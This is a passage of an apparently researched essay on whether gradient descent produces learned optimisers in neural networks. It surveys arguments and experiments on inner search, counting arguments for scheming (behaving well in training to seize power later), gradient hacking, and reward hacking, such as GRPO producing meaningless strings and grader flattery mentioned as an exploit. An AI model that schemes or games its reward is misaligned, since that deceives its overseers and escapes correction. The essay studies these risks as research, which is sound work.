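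Whether training produces a search also depends on the architecture. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can't become a search, however long training lasts. Hubinger and colleagues expected inner search to arise more easily in larger networks and in networks that can save intermediate results. They also thought developers could reduce the advantage of learning to search by hand-coding a suitable search into the system.

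### The cost of searching in a fixed-size network

Vendrov challenges the compression argument most directly, arguing in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that short programs are often extremely wasteful of computation. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order. A list of ten different items has 3,628,800 possible orders, so this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's, but this reason doesn't apply to gradient descent.

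Gradient descent has to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If scoring and improving a plan took ten steps, the network could do this only five times in a row. The search would also take up computation and memory that heuristics could have used.

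The budget model accounts for what it takes to build a search, but assumes that running the search takes nothing away from the heuristics. If each bit of search instead displaces half a bit of heuristics, it adds only ½ − 10/N bits, and the point at which the model starts to favour search moves from N = 10 to N = 20. If it displaces a whole bit, search never helps. So Vendrov accepts that training is a search for low loss, but argues that networks with an inner search will often have a higher loss than networks without one.

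Training might also favour simplicity for reasons unrelated to the loss. In the comments on the essay, a critic argues that simple behaviours fill more of parameter space than complicated ones, so training from a random starting point tends to find them. Vendrov replies with a counterexample, a network that is just a square grid of numbers transforming a list of inputs. Some grids lose information, for example by flattening a plane onto a line, and the functions they compute could be called simpler. With two inputs and two outputs, the grid has four numbers, and flattening happens only if the products of the two diagonal pairs are exactly equal. Randomly chosen numbers almost never satisfy this. Simple functions therefore don't always fill more of the space, but real networks have many layers and could well behave differently, which experiments would need to test.

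Vendrov makes an exception for tasks such as randomly generated mazes, where a network may do best by searching because there are few regularities for heuristics to exploit. The argument also does not settle whether training favours control, in Demski's sense, since a network can steer towards a target without evaluating many candidates.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Vendrov's argument mainly counts against brute-force search. Wentworth uses "search" to mean a general method that takes in any of a wide range of problems and returns a solution. Such a method can use tricks that save computation on many different problems. One trick is to drop a constraint and solve the easier problem that remains. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit ignores the walls but still gives a rough idea of which squares are promising. A search can also call itself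 to solve part of a larger problem. Someone planning a trip abroad also has to plan how to get to the airport, and can use the same planning ability for both. If one routine can handle many tasks, the resources it needs may not grow much with the number of tasks, which is the condition the budget model requires.

Vendrov replied that people solving a hard problem may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly, which is not very search-like. The disagreement is partly about what "search" means, but Wentworth's broader meaning fits the safety argument better. A network that could take in many different objectives and work out how to achieve them would be a concern even if it compared only three plans. Under this meaning, the objection that search takes a lot of computation is a stronger reason to expect inner searches that rely heavily on heuristics than to expect no inner search.

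The computation available has also grown since Vendrov wrote in 2022. Each token can depend on the ones before it, so a model with 50 sequential steps per token has 500,000 steps when it writes out 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The limit of 50 steps therefore matters much less for a search through written reasoning.

### Learning from one example at a time

Another argument against inner search is that gradient descent favours general-purpose algorithms much less strongly than evolution does. A mutation affects an organism over its whole lifetime, so natural selection favours changes that help in many situations. Gradient descent calculates which changes would help with individual training examples and then averages them. By one estimate, a neuron in the human cortex fires about 240 million times in 50 years, while a unit in a language model is used only once per training example.

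The contrast is weaker than it looks, because averaging gradients over a batch favours changes that help with many examples. For example, raising one parameter might reduce the loss on all 100 examples in a batch, with a slope of −0.1 on each. Raising another might reduce the loss on only one example, with a slope of −5, and have no effect on the rest. The average slopes are −0.1 and −0.05, so the update changes the first parameter twice as much, even though the second has a slope 50 times as steep on its one example. Optimisers that carry over part of their previous steps extend this averaging across batches.

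Transformers also reuse their weights at every token, so "once per example" understates how often the weights are used, especially in training on long written reasoning. The argument is right that training differs from evolution in this respect, but it is hard to say how much less general the resulting algorithms should be.

### No slack for harmful parts

The power of gradient descent can also be reassuring. Beren Millidge, in *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023), argues that gradient descent leaves very little slack in a network because it adjusts every connected parameter at once, in proportion to how much that parameter affects the loss. If a part of the network makes the output worse, training weakens that part, its inputs and its influence on everything downstream. Millidge infers that better optimisation methods should make AI systems safer in this respect as well as more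 capable. This is nearly the opposite of the concern that a powerful search will find dangerous optimisers.

For example, suppose part of a network adds an error of *v* to an otherwise correct answer, and the loss is *v*². The slope is 2*v*, so with a learning rate of 0.05 each step removes 10% of the error. After 22 steps, less than a tenth of the error is left.

If the part makes no difference to the answer on any training example, its slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't change it. Developers often use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would gradually remove such a part. But an unwanted objective may affect the answers in training. The maze agent reaches the doors because one part of it leads it towards red things, so training tends to preserve that part.

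The slack argument therefore applies to parts of a network that worsen its training performance, but hardly applies to a learned objective that produces the right behaviour in training. Millidge also limits the claim to an ideal form of gradient descent on data that the model's own outputs don't affect. In practice, a part that worsens performance could last for a whole training run in a region where the loss is nearly flat.

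Slack also affects the comparison between search and heuristics. If the parameters that run an inner search could lower the loss more by doing something else, gradient descent tends to repurpose them, but only if the change lowers the loss from the start. When a network already relies on a search, starting to dismantle it may raise the loss, so the search can persist. A search can also fail to form if the first steps towards it don't lower the loss.

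### One score, many objectives

Suppose training does produce a learned optimiser. Gradient descent still has no direct way to choose its objective. Hubinger and colleagues express this with two nested maximisations. Let θ be the network's parameters and π a policy:

- the learned optimiser follows the policy π_θ that maximises the expected value of O_mesa(π | θ), its learned objective;
- training looks for the θ that maximises the expected value of O_base(π_θ), the base objective.

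The learned objective affects the base optimiser's score only through the policy, so the mazes with red doors couldn't distinguish the two agents.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a lamp that can be turned on only by pressing a button, and that lights up ten seconds after the press. An agent that wants the lamp lit and an agent that wants to press the button both press it as often as possible. Each reward comes ten seconds after a press, so anyone who looks at the timing can tell that the rewards are for the lamp. The training data therefore contain the information needed to identify the right objective, but scoring the agents' behaviour does not use it.

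Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might favour the wrong objective, rather than merely fail to distinguish it from the intended one. A child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce their chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas disliking pain takes far less thinking. A network that pursues a more immediate proxy has more computation left for finding good plans, so it could have a lower loss than one that pursues the intended objective. It also needs fewer parts, because it doesn't have to represent how the proxy relates to the intended objective. Gradient descent might therefore find the proxy earlier, even if more training would later correct it.

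Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalising networks for long computations would discourage inner search, because training would do more of the optimisation in advance. But the penalty would also push any inner search that remained towards a proxy objective that takes little computation to evaluate.

### Counting the objectives that fit

Hubinger and colleagues also used a simpler argument, known as a *counting argument*. Training data that fit the intended objective usually fit many others too, so most of the learned optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong objective. The best-known version concerns *scheming*, which means behaving well during training to gain power and pursue other aims later.

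Carlsmith's version assumes a very capable model that understands how its developers are training it and gets high reward because it pursues some goal. A great many goals would give such a model a reason to scheme. A model that wanted as much hydrogen as possible and one that wanted as much gold as possible could both benefit from getting high reward until nobody could correct them. Far fewer goals lead to high reward without scheming. If we don't know which goals training favours, and have no strong reason to think it favours the harmless ones, we should take the possibility of a schemer seriously.

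Carlsmith calls this the *hazy* counting argument. In a *strict* version, the premise that most of the models that fit are schemers would be enough to conclude that training will probably produce one. Carlsmith doesn't rely on that version, because it treats training as a random draw from all the models that fit.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both. They trace the reasoning to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability unless we know something that distinguishes them. The rule leads to contradictions because the probabilities it gives depend on how we list the possibilities. Suppose we know only that a square's sides are between 0 and 2 metres long. If every length is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the sides are shorter than 1 metre. But the area is between 0 and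 4 square metres, and if every area is equally likely, that chance is 25%. Likewise, we could count a network's possible goals, the programs that would pursue them, or the parameter settings that run those programs, and each count could give a different proportion of schemers.

Belrose and Pope also point out that the same reasoning would predict severe overfitting. Suppose a network has learned to label its training photographs as cats or dogs and is then given ten new ones. If all 1,024 ways of labelling them were equally likely, it would get five right on average. Trained classifiers do far better, so counting the possibilities evidently leaves out something important about how training selects among them.

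Carlsmith replied that this doesn't make the hazy argument unreasonable. If all we know about Bob is that he went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems sensible to think he probably had Chinese food. Learning that he played golf last week, even though the city has many more cinemas than golf courses, wouldn't tell us much about his taste in food. Similarly, knowing that training avoids overfitting may tell us little about which goals it favours. Other critics added that overfitting is less of a problem today partly because researchers spent years finding ways to prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming.

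Belrose and Pope are right that a count alone gives no probability. The restaurant example is persuasive because we already know that restaurants are sensible to count. Each has to attract customers, so a thousand of them probably serve more people than one does. We have no comparable reason to count goals. But refusing to count doesn't make the probability of a schemer small. We still need evidence about the implicit bias of training, which we lack according to the hazy argument.

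Carlsmith therefore asked for a property that training favours, that explains why networks don't overfit, and that schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it isn't clear that schemers are less simple than other models. The same difficulty arises in the maze example, which involves no scheming. "Go to the door" and "go to red things" are both simple rules, so a bias towards simplicity might exclude thousands of bizarre objectives and still not favour the right one of these two.

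A bias towards simplicity could even favour schemers, because they can have a wider range of goals, including simpler ones. Carlsmith estimates that this advantage would be tiny. Any capable model needs to represent concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world, whatever its goals. The only extra parameters it needs are those that identify one of these concepts as its goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 parameters in a model with a trillion.

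If training simply selected the simplest long-term goal, and this happened to be "maximise hydrogen", then a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because the prediction ignores the path that training takes. A model trained on gold coins seems much more likely to develop some goal that involves gold.

Carlsmith objected that the rebuttal leaves out other arguments for scheming that are based on the path training takes. For example, a model might acquire a goal before it understands that developers are training it, and later realise that good behaviour would protect that goal. This possibility depends on the order in which training produces abilities and goals, so the number and simplicity of possible goals are not enough to determine whether it would happen.

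### Whether reward becomes the goal

According to an influential argument on the AI safety forums, we should not expect reinforcement learning agents to adopt getting reward as their objective, even though that objective would seem to fit every training run perfectly. Reward enters the update rule as a multiplier. When an agent reaches a door and gets a reward of 1, the update strengthens whatever computations led it there, such as recognising the colour red and moving towards it. This process does not teach the agent that reward is desirable, and it can strengthen thinking about reward only if the agent was already doing so when it acted.

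A commenter replied that this overlooks the most basic fact about gradient descent. If one model has a lower loss than another, that alone is a strong reason to expect training to find it. On this view, an agent that aims at reward will do well whenever reward is available, including where a habit or proxy would fail.

The reply treats training as a search for the model that would score best, while the original argument is based on what each successive update strengthens. These views can lead to different conclusions. Suppose, for example, that reaching the door is worth 1, but the maze also contains a hidden switch worth 10. An agent that wanted reward and knew about the switch would always press it, and would get a much higher score.

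If an ordinary agent has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the switch in each attempt, there is only about a 1% chance that it will press it in 10,000 attempts. Training will then almost certainly never reward pressing the switch, and so will not find the better-scoring agent. But if the chance is one in a thousand, the agent presses the switch about ten times. With a baseline of 1, reaching the door as usual counts for 0 and pressing the switch counts for +9, so the agent soon learns to press it habitually. The reply is therefore much stronger when an agent is likely to try the behaviour by chance.

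Even then, the agent may have learned only to press switches. A more general aim of getting reward would have an advantage if training contained so many different opportunities of this sort that separate habits could not cover them, much as variety favours search in the budget model. Without such opportunities, an agent that wants reward and one that wants to reach doors have the same loss, and the reply gives no reason to expect either.

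## Experiments that replace gradient descent

Many of these arguments depend on which networks training tends to produce among those with the same loss. To investigate this, experimenters can keep the architecture and training data fixed, find networks that fit the data without using gradient descent, and compare their behaviour on new data with that of networks trained by gradient descent.

If the results hardly change, the preference comes from the space of parameter settings, and gradient descent is just a fast way to reach a typical solution. A weaker search would then produce networks with the same tendencies, so developers would gain no safety by switching to it. If the results change a lot, the choice of optimiser partly determines the kind of network produced, and arguments that only count parameter settings leave out an important factor.

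### Why random weights might generalise

A very small classifier shows how the space of possible weights alone could favour good solutions. It multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight, adds the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. Each picture is a pair of numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. The only training picture is a cat, and a new picture, also a cat, points 18 degrees away from it.

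There are two ways to label the new picture, so if we count labellings, the chance of the right one is 50%. If we instead choose at random among the weights that label the training cat correctly, the chance is 90%, because those weights fill a half-circle of 180 degrees, and the weights in 162 of those degrees also label the new cat correctly.

The *volume hypothesis* is that something similar happens in real networks. Good solutions would then fill far more of parameter space than bad ones, so almost any method that reaches a low loss would find a good network.

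### Guess and check

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simple search called *guess and check*. It draws every parameter at random, checks whether the network labels all the training images correctly, and starts again if it doesn't.

They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes, such as two handwritten digits. Some settings of LeNet's parameters label every training image correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks found by guess and check did much better on new images than simple linear classifiers, and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

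Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights of every network and compared gradient descent with guess and check only on networks that then had similar losses, as they note in the slides of a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*. Without that restriction, gradient descent would have done far better, because most of the networks that guess and check finds have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem. The original experiments had also drawn the starting weights for gradient descent from between −1 and 1, which is much larger than usual. In a network like LeNet, multiplying one layer's weights by 100 doesn't change which class scores highest, so it doesn't affect guess and check, but it does change the loss. If the right class leads by 0.1, the slope of the loss with respect to that lead is about 0.48.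 If the lead is scaled up to 10, the slope drops to about 0.00005. Training therefore almost stops as soon as the network classifies every image correctly, even if only narrowly.

Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, large starting weights | 83.6% |
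| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the space of networks that fit the training data accounts for about 33 points of accuracy, and properly initialised gradient descent adds 13.5. Gradient descent looks more important when we compare error rates, because it reduces them from 17.2% to 3.7%. Both descriptions are fair, which is one reason people can interpret these experiments differently.

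Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but gradient descent nearly always improved them. So the best networks occupy only a small part of the space of networks that fit the data, and gradient descent moves towards them.

When Peleg and Hein made networks wider, gradient descent produced better ones and guess and check did about the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. With more layers, guess and check did worse and gradient descent either did worse or stayed level, which they attribute to the architecture. They limit their claim that depth is harmful to training sets this small.

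Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check improves with width, but that result depends on how one rescales the loss. At a fixed loss under Peleg and Hein's rescaling, accuracy falls as the networks get wider. Average accuracy over all the networks doesn't depend on the rescaling or the chosen loss, so it is the better measure here.

### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) had earlier asked a more detailed question, whether gradient descent finds each particular solution about as often as random sampling would. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, they trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They stopped each run when the network first classified every training image correctly, recorded how it labelled 100 test images, and repeated this a million times from different starting points.

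There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images. Only about one in 10²⁵ of them has three mistakes or fewer, so a network with a random labelling would almost never do so well. The trained networks made 1.88 mistakes on average, and a few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the runs.

Mingard and colleagues then estimated how often each labelling would come up if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. The same few tens of labellings dominated, typically with frequencies within a factor of ten of those from training, and the average error was 1.61%. Other versions of gradient descent, including Adam, gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues concluded that gradient descent isn't the main reason networks generalise.

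This evidence is less direct than guess and check, because nobody could draw random networks until one fitted 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues instead used a *Gaussian process*, a mathematical model that matches random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide. Peleg and Hein object that real networks are not infinitely wide, though the networks in this experiment had 1,024 units per layer, which is fairly wide for the task.

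The experiments also defined "fitting" differently. Guess and check accepts a network that classifies the images correctly, however narrow the margin. In the main comparison, the Gaussian process had to match target values of +1 and −1, which rules out many of those narrow cases. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent's advantage is associated with larger margins. The amount of data surely matters too, because 10,000 images leave much less for the search method to determine than 16 do.

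Even in this experiment, the details of the search affected which labellings it found. About a third of the real training runs produced labellings that never appeared under a mathematical approximation to gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Mingard and colleagues suspect the step size is responsible, which would fit the theory of how finite steps affect training.

Other substitutions have given similar results. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang, Emam and colleagues trained one image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 methods that don't use gradients. The network generalised far better than a linear model with every method, though some methods did better than others. Sampling noise doesn't seem to be essential either. Peleg and Hein cite work by Geiping and colleagues (2022) in which gradient descent without the noise did about as well as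 the stochastic version once it was given an explicit penalty, such as the term in the modified loss.

### Proofs about random networks

Theorists have since proved that the choice of search matters in some cases. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a 2025 paper, studies matrix factorisation, in which a network multiplies several grids of numbers together to reproduce a target grid. The two-weight model from earlier sections, which multiplies *a* by *b*, is the smallest example. The paper proves that guess and check generalises worse as these networks get wider, and that gradient descent does better in wide networks. Guess and check improves with more layers, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers, so there may be no general rule about depth.

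A more favourable result for random weights comes from Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They consider a large network whose parameters are drawn uniformly from all the settings, within fixed bounds, that fit the training data. If a much smaller network could explain the data, then the large random one will probably generalise too. Its error rate is at most roughly

*wdWD* / *n*

where *w* and *d* are the width and depth of the small network, *W* and *D* are those of the large one, and *n* is the number of training examples. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the error scales but doesn't predict its value. For a small network of width 2 and depth 2 inside one of width 100 and depth 10, the top line is 4,000, although the large network has more than 90,000 parameters.

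This is because a small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways. A solution that needs only a few units fills much more of the space of possible weights than one that needs nearly every weight to be just right, since the rest of the network can vary fairly freely as long as it doesn't interfere. Madhow and Wang prove a similar, weaker bound for data with some wrong labels.

This supports the critic who told Vendrov that simple behaviours fill more of parameter space than complicated ones, at least for networks of this kind. It also resembles what Carlsmith calls parameter simplicity. A preference for solutions that need few parameters can exist before any training begins, so premise 3 doesn't depend on gradient descent supplying one. But that preference would favour an inner search only if the search needed fewer parameters than the alternatives, and Vendrov's doubts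 about that remain.

### Training language models without gradients

Guess and check is hopeless for a language model that starts from random weights. Fine-tuning a model that gradient descent has already trained on text is much easier, and Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* with a method related to mutation and selection. At each step, they make 30 copies of the model, randomly change every parameter in each copy, and score the copies on the task. They then move the original model by a weighted average of the 30 changes, where a change's weight is positive if its copy scored above average and negative if it scored below.

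The main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average. GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer with other answers to the same question, did best among the gradient methods, with a gain of 21.4 points.

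That lead has not held up. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the same models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% for evolution strategies and 14.8% for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% and 56.4%. For a small Llama model, the evolution strategies results nearly agreed (16.8% and 15.2%), but GRPO went from 14.5% to 37.6%. Abdi and colleagues describe the two methods as within 3 to 4 points of each other, which fits most of their results, but on the Llama model GRPO was ahead by 22 points. The outcome evidently depends a great deal on how well researchers set up GRPO.

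Another finding by Qiu and colleagues is more relevant to safety. They rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, without checking whether the answers were right. GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, an example of *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The reward hacking stopped when they penalised the model more heavily for drifting from its original behaviour. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without a penalty and showed no reward hacking.

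The proposed explanation is that evolution strategies improve the average score of many randomly perturbed copies of the model. Suppose one set of parameters scores 1 but its neighbours average 0.2, while another set and its neighbours all score 0.8. Evolution strategies would favour the second. If exploits tend to stop working when the parameters change slightly, the method would tend to avoid them. A more robust exploit, such as reliably flattering the grader, would survive the perturbations. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one reward on one model, with four runs per setting.

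### Same accuracy, different weights

Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in other ways. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks. On Countdown, 100 steps of evolution strategies raised accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, and GRPO raised it to 74.5%. They then trained the model on all four tasks in turn and measured how far its parameters had moved.

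The table below gives these distances. Hoy and colleagues attribute the large ones mostly to a random walk. Random drift alone should produce a distance of √(α²*dT*/*N*), where α is the learning rate, *d* the number of parameters, *T* the number of steps and *N* the number of copies. The last column gives this distance for their settings of α = 0.00075, *N* = 30 and 100 steps per task.

| Tasks completed | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Random drift alone |
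|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 87.28 | 86.6 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 122.76 | 122.5 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 149.99 | 150.0 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 173.00 | 173.2 |

Nearly all the movement is noise in directions that hardly affect the task. The two methods moved the parameters in almost perpendicular directions, as we would expect from noise, because two random directions in a space with 4 billion dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

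Hoy and colleagues also tested models on the straight line between the two solutions and found no serious drop in accuracy. A line between two good solutions can pass through worse ones. In the two-weight model, whose loss is (2*ab* − 6)², (1, 3) and (3, 1) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (2, 2), has a loss of (8 − 6)² = 4. The language models are more like two points on the same plateau, so the distance between them isn't enough to show that they solve the task in different ways.

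The drift had side effects, though. After all four tasks, the model trained by evolution strategies had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while the GRPO model had risen slightly to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the GRPO model got slightly worse and the other model improved. Abdi and colleagues saw a clearer loss in a single run with evolution strategies. The model's accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense kept falling after its Countdown score had levelled off, and ended about 10% below its best, while GRPO caused no such decline.

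So the search can affect abilities that the reward ignores. A preference that never affected the reward could change in the same way, but neither group tested for one.

### Random guesses around a trained model

It is still puzzling that 30 random changes per step are enough to train a model with billions of parameters. Gan and Isola (2026) propose in *Neural Thickets* that this works because large trained models have many better parameter settings close to their own. When they added random noise to the parameters of Qwen models, the fraction of changes that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size.

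They then removed the step-by-step search. Their method makes thousands of randomly changed copies of one trained model (5,000 in one of the main tests), keeps the 50 that score best, and decides each answer by a vote among them. It mostly matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies that used the same amount of training computation, on mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry tasks with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

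The comparison has some weaknesses. Running 50 models takes 50 times as much computation per answer as running one, although the single best guess did reasonably well on some tasks. Some of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning, which Gan and Isola say is also true of some of the competing methods.

Most of the improved versions were specialists, better at one task and worse at others. To find out where these specialists come from, Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue simple curves. Random changes to an untrained network did almost nothing useful. Random changes to a network trained on many kinds of curve produced networks that specialised in different kinds. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so random changes had nothing left to improve.

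The initial training on varied data therefore seems to contribute most of a model's ability, after which a very weak search can bring out a particular skill. This means that limiting the optimiser's power may do little to reduce the risks of fine-tuning. But gradient descent did the initial training for all of these language models, so the experiments don't show that a weak search could have built the skills.

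### How much depends on a powerful search

Building a capable network from scratch requires a powerful search. If a random network labelled each image by coin toss, guess and check would need about 65,000 tries to fit 16 images, 4 billion for 32, and 10³⁰¹ for 1,000. Real random networks don't behave exactly like coin tosses, but Peleg and Hein also found that the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of images. They therefore used a few dozen images at most.

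The problem of unintended objectives doesn't depend on that power. If somebody could run guess and check on the mazes with red doors, it would accept any network that reached the doors, including one that was heading for red things. Premise 5, that many objectives can produce the same behaviour in training, holds for any method that selects networks by their behaviour.

Premise 4, that training can arrive at a learned optimiser by small steps, applies only to searches that move step by step, which guess and check does not. In the budget model of the previous section, gradual training missed the better network because an unfinished search brought no benefit, but a random draw could land on the finished version directly. Gradient descent may therefore be *less* likely than random sampling to produce some kinds of learned optimiser. If volume matters most, though, objections based on reachability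 are weaker.

According to Premise 11, evolution produced inner optimisers because of features that gradient descent lacks. If the space being searched matters more than the search method, the two processes' differences in noise and step size matter less to this comparison, and so does their similarity in climbing a slope. The difference between searching genomes and searching weights would matter more.

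The evidence so far suggests that the space rules out most of the absurd solutions and that the search influences which of the remaining ones training reaches. How far this extends to inner search is unknown, because these experiments measured only accuracy, distances between weights and changes in outputs. None of the networks trained from scratch had to plan anything, and the fine-tuned language models started with whatever planning ability their first training had given them. A network that compares routes could score the same on every test used here as one that has memorised them, so detecting inner search requires examining what a network computes.

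## Experiments that look for optimisation inside trained networks

To look for optimisation inside a trained network, researchers examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. Most experiments look for either learning, where the network fits a small model to examples in its prompt, or planning, where it works out later moves or words before producing the next one.

### A gradient step in one attention layer

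Transformers learn from examples in a prompt largely through *attention*, which lets each token collect information from other tokens. For each token, an attention layer scores the other tokens, multiplies each one's contents by its score and adds up the results. Before multiplying, standard transformers rescale the scores to be positive and add up to 1, an operation called *softmax*. *Linear attention* omits this step, which makes it simple enough to follow by hand.

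Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for *y* when *x* = 3. The rule is *y* = 2*x*, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent could fit the model *y* = *wx* to the examples by reducing the loss ½Σ(*y* − *wx*)². Let the starting weight be *w* = 0 and the learning rate be η = 0.1. The gradient is −Σ(*y* − *wx*)*x*, which is initially −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. One step gives *w* = 1, so the model predicts 3.

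A linear attention layer can produce the same 3 without computing *w*, by doing gradient descent's multiplications in a different order. Suppose the layer scores each example by multiplying the new input by the example's input, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The examples' contents are their *y* values, so the weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. A factor of 0.1 in the layer's parameters turns 30 into 3.

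The layer also makes predictions for the examples themselves, and subtracts these from their *y* values. That leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation on the errors and adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5 to the prediction:

| Layers or steps | Implied *w* | Errors on the two examples | Prediction for *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
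| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives a construction, for inputs of any size, in which each layer takes one step of gradient descent by updating the data that passes through it, while the parameters stay fixed.

The factor of 0.1 acts as a learning rate, which has to be set by ordinary training. In this example, a factor of 0.2 would give exactly 6 after one layer. But for the examples (2, 4) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, it would give *w* = 5.2 instead of 2. The best fixed factor is therefore a compromise across the kinds of prompt that occur in training.

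### Transformers that learned the same calculation

The construction only shows that suitable parameters exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts of ten examples, each with ten input numbers. Each prompt used a new random rule, so the layer couldn't succeed by memorising one.

On 10,000 new prompts, the trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate, and both got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. The parameters also matched. After a simple rescaling, the researchers averaged the trained parameters with the hand-built ones, and the resulting layer had the same loss as either. This match between parameters is much stronger evidence that the trained layer implements gradient descent than similar behaviour alone.

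However, the setup left training few good alternatives to gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that for this kind of layer and task, the parameters with the lowest loss implement one gradient step. The experiment therefore supports premise 4, that training can reach such an algorithm, in a very easy case. It provides little evidence about whether training would still produce an optimiser in an architecture that allowed good alternatives.

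Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for curvature. For a five-layer network, this variant needed ten tuned numbers: a learning rate and a correction for each layer. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies the theory of such corrections and notes that it is hard even to define what it means for a transformer to learn gradient descent for functions in general.

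These networks were trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models are trained to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to that setting by training transformers to continue sequences of numbers. In each sequence, a different hidden rule turns each number into the next. The sequence 1, 2, 4 contains both examples from the table, since 1 leads to 2 and 2 leads to 4.

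To use these pairs, a network first has to bring neighbouring items together. In the trained networks, von Oswald and colleagues could read the previous item from the first layer's output at the current position. The next item became easier to read with each later layer, as expected if each layer took another step towards the answer. As sequences got longer, the errors of transformers with three and seven attention layers fell in almost the same way as those of a theoretical optimiser after three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned that optimiser for its own performance, not to imitate the transformers.

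The evidence for these deeper networks is less direct than for the single layer, because it rests mainly on information that can be read from the networks and on similar errors. For deep linear networks, the researchers could also replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer) with an expression that has only 16, almost without loss, but they found that expression hard to interpret as an optimiser.

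When these sequence predictors were given ordinary examples, as an input, its answer, the next input and so on, they also used each answer to predict the next input. For the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, where the intended pairs are (1, 2) and (3, 6), fitting every neighbouring pair includes the spurious (2, 3) and gives *w* ≈ 1.86 instead of 2. As in the maze problem, though on a smaller scale, the network's ability to fit a model carried over to the new task, along with an inner objective that no longer quite suited it. Training a single separator token to go between the examples reduced the problem.

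### Whether pretrained language models do this

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that such results don't extend to language models trained on natural text. The hand-built construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some parameter grids to be zero, and real models such as LLaMA-7B have a far smaller share of zeros.

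They also pointed out that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, while language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. LLaMA-7B was more sensitive to order than even the versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time.

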